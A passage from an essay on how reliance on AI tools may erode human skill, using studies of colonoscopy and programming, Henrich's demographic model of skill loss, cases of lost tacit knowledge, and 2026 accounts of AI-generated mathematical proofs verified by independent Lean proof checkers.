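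These doctors, however, still did nearly half of their examinations without the software, which ran only on certain days. If it harmed their skill within three months, it probably made them look less carefully, since they can hardly have forgotten what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to such software become less focused and less motivated when they work without it.

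The software may not have caused the fall. On days when they had it, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, also down from 28.4 per cent before. That gap could be chance, but it suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed as well. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Most of the fall came from five female doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, and an unusually high rate in a small group often falls back by itself. The change among the fourteen men was small enough to be chance. The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

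Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without such software, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before | With AI | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
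| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group ended up significantly better or worse than it had started. But the margin of error for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The experienced doctors also gained nothing from the software while they had it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review that cites one study that found a fall and one that didn't, calls the evidence on lost skills inconsistent.

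Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The harm may therefore be real but temporary. If so, it would matter little when a tool disappears for good, because people would recover their skill by working without it. It would matter more for people who check a tool's output, since they have to stay alert while the tool is still working and usually right.

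### Learning a skill with the tool already there

The doctors in both studies could do the job before they had the software. New scientists may never learn to work without their tools, which is the second kind of loss that Sparrow and Hatherley described. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers, who had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks using Trio, a Python library new to all of them. Half could consult an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

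The programmers who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others averaged 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The assisted group wasn't significantly faster either. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, which is what a checker has to do. Shen and Tamkin think the unassisted programmers learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

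More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although The Next Web's *Never-skilling*, named for novices who never become good at their work, describes them as mostly junior. An established scientist who learns a new method with an AI assistant may have the same difficulty as a student.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The four who had it write everything averaged 39 per cent, and the four who kept asking it to check their code for bugs averaged 24 per cent. Seven others, who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors, averaged 65 per cent, about the same as the programmers without AI. These groups are tiny, and people who choose to ask about concepts may be better learners anyway.

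AI may also help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with polyp-marking software later performed better colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it. But they studied only six doctors and used past records, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

People who rely on a tool may lose patience as well as skill. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised trials with 1,222 people. In the largest, everyone tried three easy fraction problems and then eleven more, for which only one group had an AI assistant. Both groups then tried three final problems without help. The assistant group solved 71 per cent of these, and the other group solved 77 per cent. In a similar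 trial on reading comprehension, the figures were 76 and 89 per cent, and the assistant group skipped 8 per cent of the reading questions, compared with 1 per cent for the other group.

Participants received the same pay however they answered, and the final test came at the end of a session of about 15 minutes. The unassisted group had also just practised on all the earlier problems. So the trials show that people who let an assistant do their practice miss the benefit of practising, but not that anybody lost a skill they already had. The skipping may be more worrying for science, because checkers spend most of their time reading results that turn out to be fine, and it is easy to give up on such work.

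None of this evidence shows that scientists as a whole can no longer question their tools. *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*, which warned of a generation of scientists who can't, describes its own account of the risks as intentionally exaggerated. But the findings pose a problem for both views. The individual view requires every user to check the tool's work, which users who learned by delegating may be unable to do. The community view requires this only of specialists, but specialists start out as ordinary practitioners. A student becomes the department's expert on regression because she fits a lot of regressions, turns out to be good at it, and gets curious about the ones that go wrong. If nobody in a field does this work any more, the field can still appoint specialists, but it has to choose them without knowing who would be good and then teach them from the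 beginning.

### A model of how groups lose skills

A formula from anthropology describes how a group's skill can depend on having many people to choose from. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) tried to explain why Tasmanians had such simple tools when Europeans arrived. Rising seas had cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. The Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of those and hundreds more. The Tasmanians' ancestors had made bone tools, but these became rarer over several thousand years and then disappeared. Henrich argues that the isolated population was too small to keep its most difficult skills.

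In his model, *N* learners all try to copy the most skilled person in their group. Most do worse than that person, typically by an amount α, because the skill is hard to learn. But learners vary, and β measures how much. Occasionally one surpasses the teacher through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies that learner. A large group is more likely to have such a learner than a small one.

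Henrich assumes that the learners' results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The formula then takes three steps:

1. The best of *N* people is, on average, β ln *N* above the group's mean.
2. The most common result among those who copy this person is α lower.
3. The long upper tail puts the copiers' average 0.577β above their most common result.

Adding these up, the group's average skill changes in each generation by

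−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

which is negative if *N* is smaller than

*N*\* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

The ratio α/β says how hard a skill is to copy, compared with how much learners differ. The number of learners a group needs rises very quickly with it:

| α/β | Learners needed to keep the skill |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | about 11 |
| 5 | about 83 |
| 7 | about 616 |
| 8 | about 1,670 |

Henrich works from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians when Europeans arrived. He leaves out children and assumes that men and women learned different skills, so 800 to 1,000 people would have been learning any one skill. That is enough people to keep improving a skill with a ratio of 7, but a skill with a ratio of 8 would slowly deteriorate. This would explain why the Tasmanians' stone tools became somewhat finer over the same millennia that their bone tools disappeared.

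Because the formula uses the logarithm of *N*, halving a group always lowers its change in skill per generation by the same amount, about 0.69β. The effect is the same whether a field shrinks from 2,000 people to 1,000 or from 20 to 10, although the smaller field is more likely to have been close to its limit already.

### Objections to the model

The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools may have been adequate, and that the toolkits of hunter-gatherers depend more on their environment and way of life than on their numbers. Henrich had partly anticipated this by pointing out that the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar but harsher climate, used bows, nets and barbed spears. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north.

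*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) challenges the assumption that everyone copies the best person. In its simulations, a group's size did not affect its skill if people copied whatever was most common or learned only from a parent. If people copied someone at random, size mattered only within a certain range. Studies of small societies suggest that children learn mostly from their parents and then refine their skills.

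Henrich had also considered learning from parents, and found that the threshold stays the same as long as some people copy the best. So the two sides' calculations are compatible, and they disagree about how people in such societies actually learned. Vaesen and colleagues raise another objection, more important for science, that the model ignores practice. People improve by practising, so a group that has lost its best members could make up for the loss by training longer.

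Laboratory experiments partly support Henrich. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of two to sixteen people play a computer game in which they learned to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. Larger groups lost less of what they had learned and made more improvements. In the same year Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues had students pass skills down chains of ten "generations". When students could learn from five predecessors instead of one, their chains got better at editing images and lost less of their skill at tying knots. But Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen had found earlier that having more people to learn from made no difference to how well participants built paper aeroplanes. In 2016 Derex and Robert Boyd found that groups did better when their members were only partly in contact, because these groups kept a wider range of solutions to combine.

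Neither 83 nor 616 is a reliable estimate of how many people a scientific skill needs, because nobody has measured α or β for any of the skills in question, and raising the ratio from 5 to 7 makes the answer seven times larger. Scientists also don't learn mainly by imitating the best living practitioner. A statistics student has textbooks, including some by people who died long ago, and can practise on problems with known answers, such as NIST's certified datasets, so she can find her own mistakes and keep trying until she gets it right. For the arithmetic of a regression, these aids may reduce α almost to zero.

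The model is still useful for comparing ways to organise a field. If only the twenty specialists in the invented field ever learn to work without the tool, and only from one another, they can sustain a skill with a ratio of up to about 3.6. If all 2,000 researchers learn it and the next generation copies the best of them, the limit rises to about 8.2. The higher limit is a reason to have everyone learn the skill once, even if most then stop using it. The model also predicts that groups first lose the skills that are hardest to copy. A field might therefore still have many people who can run a standard test after losing everyone who could diagnose an unusual fault.

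### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Textbooks can't fully preserve tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people can use but can't completely put into words. In the 1970s Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. None succeeded using written sources alone. They needed contact with someone who had built a working one, and talking to a go-between who hadn't built one was not enough.

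Bisht and colleagues list things that laboratories seldom publish, such as which reagents vary between suppliers, which protocols work only after an undocumented adjustment, and which materials several groups have tried and abandoned. A field could preserve some of this knowledge just by keeping records of its failed experiments. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which a machine learning model trained on previously unpublished failures was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new crystals.

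Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, doubt that records can ever be enough to preserve a skill. They argue that people learn to prove theorems by attempting, failing and revising, not by reading finished proofs. This fits Shen and Tamkin's finding that programmers who had to deal with more errors learned more. But a learner can use good records to find out what to attempt and to avoid some of the failures.

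In a 1995 article, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that if designing nuclear weapons requires judgment that people pass on in person (tacit knowledge), the world could partly "uninvent" the weapons if it stopped designing them for long enough. As evidence, they pointed to later bomb programs. The Soviet Union had detailed information from spies, and British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war, yet both countries took longer than the Manhattan Project. But the Manhattan Project had far more money and people, so missing know-how can't be the whole explanation.

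The US government later had similar trouble with Fogbank, the code name for a classified material in some of its warheads. A plant in Tennessee made the material until 1989. When the government needed more to refurbish the W76 warhead, it had few records of the process, and almost everyone who had worked on it had retired or left. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the problems had cost $69 million and caused a delay of at least a year.

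Engineers reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from the available records, but the product still wasn't right. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, a modern cleaning step was removing an impurity from one of the ingredients that Fogbank needed to work properly. The old process had left the impurity in, but the people who made the original material had never known it was needed.

The retired workers therefore couldn't have supplied the missing fact in any interview. But people who keep doing a job can preserve a skill even when none of them knows everything it depends on. If the plant had never stopped, the first batch made with the cleaner ingredient would probably have failed, and someone would have looked for the reason.

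Mathematics can also depend on knowledge held by few people, even though a proof is supposed to be complete on paper. Michael Freedman proved the disc embedding theorem in 1981, and it became fundamental to the study of four-dimensional shapes. His paper left out many details, and for decades only a handful of mathematicians fully understood the argument. Others could use the theorem but had great difficulty learning why it was true. (Mathematicians have had a similar worry about the classification of finite simple groups.) In 2013 Freedman explained the proof in lectures for a programme at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in Bonn. A group of mostly younger topologists eventually turned this material into a book of about 500 pages, *The Disc Embedding Theorem* (2021).

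Freedman could still answer questions more than thirty years after the proof. If the group had started after he and the few others who understood it had died, they would have had to reconstruct the missing steps, much as the Fogbank engineers did. They might have succeeded, but they could not have known beforehand how long it would take, or whether a step was missing because it was false.

The US Navy recovered the skill of navigating by the stars more easily. The Naval Academy dropped the subject from its core teaching in the late 1990s, and the wider Navy stopped training people in it the following decade, because satellite navigation was much better. The Navy brought the training back for ships' navigators in 2011, and the academy resumed teaching it in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt the satellites. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, since its students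 need the subject for a Coast Guard licence.

Star navigation is also unusually easy to relearn. The method is in books and the tables come out every year. A learner can take a sighting on any clear night and check the result against the satellite position. Satellite navigation made the skill seem unnecessary, but it can help to teach it for as long as the system works. Hutchins's navigators lost their compass on the way into harbour and had no such chance to practise first.

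Researchers in the invented field could similarly practise by analysing a small dataset by hand and comparing their result with the tool's. If they wait until the supplier has withdrawn the tool, they will have to learn without that comparison.

### How long a field needs to rebuild a skill

Suppose the supplier withdraws the tool and the field needs 500 people who can do the analysis without it. If each person with the skill can train two others in three years, and those two then start teaching as well, the number of people with the skill triples every three years.

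| Years since the tool was withdrawn | Starting with 20 people | Starting with 2 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 2 |
| 3 | 60 | 6 |
| 6 | 180 | 18 |
| 9 | 540 | 54 |
| 12 | 1,620 | 162 |
| 15 | the whole field | 486 |

A field that starts with twenty skilled people has more than 500 in nine years, while one that starts with two takes a little over fifteen. This is fairly favorable to the community view, because starting with a tenth as many people delays the recovery by only about six years. But urgent work can't wait that long, and after three years the first field has sixty people to do it while the second has six.

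The assumption about teaching is also optimistic. If careers last thirty years, a reserve of twenty people stays the same size by training two new people every three years, so each member trains, on average, one successor in a career. After the tool disappears, the same people would have to teach twenty times as fast, with hardly any teaching experience, while the rest of the field is asking them to do its analyses. If training someone took six years instead of three, all the times in the table would double.

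A field could avoid some of this by enlarging its reserve while the tool still works, but its specialists would check fewer results in the meantime. If the twenty specialists gave half their checking time to teaching, they would check 250 results a year instead of 500, and their chance of catching a fault that spoils 100 results a year would fall from 78 to 53 per cent. The loss would be temporary, since the people they trained could soon start checking too.

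The table also assumes that nobody leaves. Suppose instead that all twenty specialists will retire in five years. They can finish one round of teaching, which produces forty successors, but not a second. After nine years the field has 360 people with the skill instead of 540, and it doesn't reach 500 until the next round of training ends in the twelfth year. If all twenty will retire in two years, they can't finish training anybody, so the field has no reserve to rebuild from except what they manage to write down.

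Having all the specialists in one place is a similar risk. Suppose there are twenty, and each has a one-in-ten chance of leaving the field in the next three years. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty leave is 0.1²⁰, which is practically zero. But if they all work in one laboratory, and it has a one-in-ten chance of closing in that time and ending their careers in the field, the chance of losing them all is at least one in ten, however many there are. They may also have learned from the same teacher, in which case they probably have the same gaps in their knowledge and miss the same errors.

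Counting the people who have a skill can therefore be misleading. The *European Red List of Insect Taxonomists*, a 2022 report for the European Commission, rates Europe's expertise in identifying and naming insects separately for each order, in the style of lists of endangered species. It found shortages in many orders. A total for the whole continent would hide these shortages, because someone who can tell hundreds of beetles apart may be unable to identify parasitic wasps.

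Many of these people don't hold a job in the subject either. In 2012 Benoît Fontaine and colleagues reported that amateurs and retired professionals had described about 60 per cent of the new land and freshwater animals found in Europe over a decade. If a museum closed its last post in a group of insects, the number of new species described might not fall for years, because its former staff would still be describing them at home, unpaid.

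## What a few proof checkers can secure for all of mathematics

A program can certify that a proof is correct, but not that a taxonomist has named a wasp correctly. In November 2026, mathematicians used such programs to accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, their most famous open problem, the day after its release, although nobody had read it. Much of that verdict depended on a handful of people, so this is probably the best case for the community view.

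### What a proof checker does

A proof in a journal skips the steps that its author expects readers to fill in. A formal proof includes every step, down to the basic rules of logic, so that a program called a proof checker can test each one. The most popular proof checker among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Hales (2026) says in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that writing the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years by hand. In 2026 AI systems became good at this work, and Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines of formal proof for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

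In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type. To check a proof, Lean works out the proof's type and compares it with the statement. For example, a proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If someone applies that function to a proof of something else, Lean rejects the step.

The part of Lean that checks proofs is called the kernel. The rest of Lean, and any AI system that writes proofs for it, can be full of faults, because the kernel should reject a bad proof. So a mathematician who wants to rely on a theorem has to trust the kernel and check that the formal statement means what it is supposed to.

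The statement can contain small errors. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

People therefore still have to read statements, which takes knowledge of both Lean and the subject. They also have to build and maintain kernels, which takes logic and programming but no knowledge of the theorem. Nobody has to follow the proof to certify the result.

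Unlike the twenty specialists in the invented field, a kernel checks every step of every proof it is given, so a one-off error such as a dropped minus sign has almost no chance of getting through. A fault in the kernel could affect any proof, but that is a systematic error, which a small reserve is good at finding.

Somebody still has to look for wrong statements theorem by theorem, because each is a one-off error. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. On Xena, Buzzard counts around 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who knew only that the paper "comes with Lean code" would probably draw the wrong conclusion about what had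 been checked.

### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeta function, a function that encodes the prime numbers. He had found the proof with the AI system Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier 2026) describes an archive of 175,187 Lean files, with about 17 million lines and no comments. Someone who read one line per second for eight hours a day would finish in about 590 days. Alpöge published a four-page note with the archive but no paper. A prose draft had run past 250,000 pages, and he wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

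On 21 November, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, answered all four questions that Buzzard had published eight days earlier. He had proposed asking them about Lean code, particularly if an AI system wrote it.

The first question is whether the formal statement is the right one. Alpöge used the definition in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which more than 700 people have helped to write. In ordinary notation it reads:

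if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* ≠ 1 and *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is ½

A number theorist can check that line in a minute. Experts had also checked it, and Mathlib's definition of ζ, before anyone had a proof to defend.

Buzzard next asks whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. This can be hard to test. When he checked Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he could finish only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 500 gigabytes. Andrew Sutherland of MIT had compiled every file of the Riemann proof by the end of the first afternoon. By the next day dozens of people had done the same, and all had produced the same exported proof.

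Code can also compile but prove the wrong thing. One file among 17 million lines might redefine a term so that a theorem with the right name has a trivial meaning. Volunteers therefore wrote a separate file that contained only the theorem's statement and relied only on Mathlib. Two independent tools then compared this statement with the one Alpöge's code proved, and the statements matched.

The last question is whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel, which people can test by running other kernels. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that a kernel called nanoda accepted the whole proof in just under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and one called con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64. Lean's own kernel and another, lean4lean, accepted all 175,187 files one by one. By 22 November, a fifth checker, con-ron, had accepted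 the proof, and other people had contributed several more checkers.

The dozens of people who compiled the code showed that the files were complete and that everyone had the same copy. They could not have exposed a bug in the kernel, because they were all using the same kernel, like HP-35 owners comparing answers. Protection against kernel bugs came from the far smaller number of people who can write a kernel.

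| Task | Who could do it in November 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Compile the code | Dozens of people with large enough computers |
| Run a checker on the exported proof | Anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory |
| Judge the statement | Mathematicians who know Lean and some number theory |
| Write a new kernel | The authors of a few dozen checkers |
| Prove that a kernel is sound | A handful |
| Explain the whole proof | Nobody |

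### A bug in July and a new checker by October

If a kernel accepts even one false theorem, it can be made to accept any statement, because anything follows from a contradiction. In July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted one. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, says that Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour.

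The disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent kernel, because of a different bug. Nanoda's developer had already fixed that bug, so the current version would have rejected the disproof. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its author had copied that part of the design. People who write programs separately can still make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's students did, but copying a design makes shared mistakes almost certain.

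In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival system Isabelle, thinks Lean's kernel does too much, and that much of this could be built outside it from simpler rules. He also wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. Two days later de Moura reported several such cases, in which an AI system from OpenAI had helped find more mistakes in Lean's kernel and nanoda caught all of them. People had gone looking for those mistakes, so Paulson may still be right about errors that turn up by accident, but a second kernel is clearly worth running.

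A better remedy is a kernel that comes with a proof of its own soundness. Mario Carneiro had been working towards one for years with lean4lean but had not finished. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how another was built in time. Joachim Breitner, who works for the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, took leave from July, before the birth of his first child. He found it hard not to work, and having no assignment encouraged him to try riskier ideas.

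On 30 July he asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its own steps in a simpler logical system. After a few weeks the checker could handle a good part of Mathlib, but it was never going to be fast enough, and he eventually abandoned it. He still calls the attempt a crucial step, because while building the checker he made a tool that constructs complicated Lean definitions out of a few basic ones.

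By 15 October Lean came with con-leche, the first Lean kernel that is written in Lean and has a proof of consistency. De Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Claude wrote the program and the proof under heavy supervision by Breitner. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, which is slightly circular, but a bug in the official kernel would matter only if con-leche's proof depended on it. A fault in the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still cause errors, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method.

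Alpöge released his proof five weeks later. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean couldn't process it because it used a kind of definition they didn't support, but a newer version of con-leche could. So the field needed both the checker and somebody who was still working on it.

Without Breitner's work that summer, nanoda, lean4lean and Lean's kernel would still have accepted the proof, and most mathematicians would probably have trusted the result. But they would have had a weaker answer for anyone who raised what happened in July. It is a little uncomfortable that Claude helped to find the proof, wrote con-leche and helped Sutherland run his checks. This would be a serious problem if the result depended on con-leche alone, but nanoda and Lean's kernel are older and have other authors.

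### The classification of finite simple groups

Unlike the Riemann proof, which began as code that nobody had read, the classification of finite simple groups began as a proof by people who could explain their own parts of it. Mathematicians worried that those people would die before anyone else learned the proof. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to turn a cube that leave it looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, roughly as whole numbers break down into primes, and the classification lists every finite simple group. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

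Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but it still had a gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled in 2004 with another 1,221 pages. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon had meanwhile started to rewrite the whole proof in a more orderly form. The first volume appeared in 1994, two years after Gorenstein's death, and the tenth in 2023, with more to come. By then many of the people who had built the proof had retired or died. Young mathematicians had little reason to master it, since the theorem was already proved and they could cite it.

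In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked version of the proof that classifies the finite simple groups. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, the project's page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, credits 31 people, eight of them as mathematical contributors. The formalization followed the original papers, not the unfinished rewrite of the proof.

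Most of the errors they found in those papers were minor, such as misprints or conditions an author had forgotten to state, but 34 were serious enough for Axiom to call them noteworthy. The worst had gone unnoticed for forty years in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which helps to show that the list is complete. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its 1986 proof depended on a false claim. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the group PSL₂(49) is a counterexample to that claim. It has only 58,800 elements, whereas the largest group on the list of exceptions has about 8 × 10⁵³.

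Anyone who cites the classification can now rely almost completely on the formal proof, instead of hoping that a few retired experts remember why some step is valid. The formal proof also can't have the kind of gap that made Freedman's disc embedding paper so hard to learn from, because Lean would have rejected a proof with a missing step.

The formal proof has replaced less of the reserve's other work. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional groups, and Buzzard writes on Xena that he hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's agents proved the theorem. If one of the 26 definitions described the wrong group, a real simple group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof should exist. The proof is therefore good evidence for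 the definitions, though it is odd to use a proof to check the statement it proves.

The experts also helped with the repair. Axiom consulted several of the group theorists whose work the classification rests on, and Huxiu reports that the new argument came from a collaboration with Lyons and Solomon and used a theory Solomon had published in 1976. The agents might have found a way around the false claim by themselves, but this repair didn't test that, because both men were still available to help, as they might not have been twenty years later.

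Axiom's version does not much help a person who wants to learn the classification. At fifty lines to a page, it would fill about 860,000 pages, more than fifty times the length of the original. Someone puzzled by a step in an old paper can now look up how it works, but the code is a poor place to learn why anyone thought of it. The unfinished rewrite by Lyons, Solomon and their co-authors may have become more useful, since its readers no longer have to worry whether the theorem is true.

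### Whether a certified proof is enough

Some philosophers and mathematicians think proof checkers secure the less important part of mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that proofs should be intelligible and that mathematicians should be able to share the ideas in them. They reason that a proof is special because it lets you believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. In principle you can go through the argument yourself, but nobody can do that with 17 million lines of code.

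Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, makes a similar point in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but says this is "also basically an appeal to authority". He is right that it is a kind of epistemic dependence, but mathematicians already depended on authority when they cited the classification, and in the case of the Unbalanced Group Theorem the authority had made a mistake. A sceptic with a big enough computer can at least rerun Lean's check within a few hours.

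The wider profession objected to how AI companies were releasing results even before the Riemann proof. In June 2026 a group of researchers published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. Under its guidelines, people should follow the principles of open science and "affirm the humanity of authorship". In September, Tao (2026) posted a sharper declaration by 25 Fields Medalists, including himself, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It gathered more than 7,000 signatures within a week. Goedecke (2026), in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, quotes its central claim that solving problems is only a means to understanding, and that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

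The declaration also criticizes companies for rushing to announce solutions without writing them up properly, isolating the new methods or citing earlier work. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, agrees, but doesn't think mathematicians have made understanding their main goal either, because they have not taken good care of students and ideas. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes how he announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on a conference slide and never wrote out the proof. He had hoped a young mathematician would do it, but came to think that by claiming the result he had removed any reason for someone else to bother. If he is right, an AI company that announces hundreds of theorems could do the same to hundreds of problems.

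Other people think certainty can come first and explanation later. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that ideas about what counts as a proof have always changed. It may take many mathematicians to understand what an AI system produces, he says, but that was already true of the classification. Goedecke adds that it is easier to work out why something is true once you know that it is, because you no longer fear that you are wasting your time.

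Certainty is also useful when nobody can explain the proof. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those whose other steps are sound are now theorems. A readable proof, moreover, can be wrong. On the day Alpöge released his code, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that an expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, several people using AI models had reported problems in it.

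But Nguyen's comparison with the classification holds only in part. No single person understood the whole classification, but each part had an author who understood it, as with Hardwig's physics paper. No one yet understands large parts of the Riemann proof. By Heidari and Mohseni's standard, the proof is a verified finding that people still have to understand.

A formal proof may not support the explanation that comes with it. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof, and the paper reports that they don't correspond. A Lean proof can establish the theorem even if the written proof, which people learn from, contains a mistake.

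### Who is explaining the new proofs

A new proof can be explained quickly when someone who knows the relevant work is available. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI released a proof that non-sofic groups exist, which settled an old question in geometric group theory. Thom (2026), in *On the existence of non-sofic groups*, recalls waking up the next day to emails asking for his opinion. He saw that a decisive step relied on work by Gábor Kun and on his own joint work with Kun, and he explained the ideas on the website MathOverflow within days. Someone without that background would probably have needed much longer.

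Thom also co-wrote a position paper in *AI and Mathematical Research* (Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom, 2026). They say that the correctness requirements stay the same whatever tool a mathematician uses, and that there are some things mathematicians must not delegate.

The Riemann proof is harder because it draws on so much of the number theory of the last fifty years. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide that first appeared within days, divides the proof into 14 components. According to the guide, one very hard estimate limits how far a certain sum over primes can rise on long stretches of numbers. Fairly standard analysis then shows that no zero can lie to the right of the line where the real part is ½, and a symmetry of the zeta function rules out the left side as well. Number theorists already understand the last two steps but not yet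 the estimate, where nearly all of the difficulty lies. Alpöge plans to give talks and write the proof up properly, and expects it to become far simpler.

AI can do some of this work too. TheHigherGeometer (2026), who posts on a social network for mathematicians, quotes a commentator who found most of OpenAI's October papers hard to read, even for experts. A colleague had asked Claude for a clearer account of one of them and got it, and the commentator wondered why OpenAI hadn't done the same. The commentator predicts that people will eventually read, understand and if necessary fix the proofs, but that it will take time. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) suggests searching for shorter equivalents of the proofs AI finds by spotting recurring patterns and naming them. A short proof can still be baffling, but 17 million lines without a comment could probably be made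 much clearer.

### Sciences without a formal statement

De Toffoli and Duede point out that a proof can command agreement in a way that evidence in other sciences can't. A formal proof is also unusually easy to share, because everything needed to decide whether it is correct is in one file, which Sutherland put on his website. Somebody may have to go back to the laboratory to check a predicted protein structure, because even a large file about a protein doesn't contain the protein itself.

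Stating the results formally is a bigger obstacle. A few people had to write Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis carefully, and then everyone could use it. In the invented field, each of the 10,000 results a year comes from its own data and answers its own question, so somebody would have to ask Buzzard's first question 10,000 times. For most of those results, nobody could write a complete formal answer. Lean could confirm that a program had found the least-squares estimate for a set of numbers, because that is a mathematical claim, but not that an extra year of schooling raises wages by that amount. The claim about wages also depends on who answered the survey, whether they told the truth and what else differed between them.

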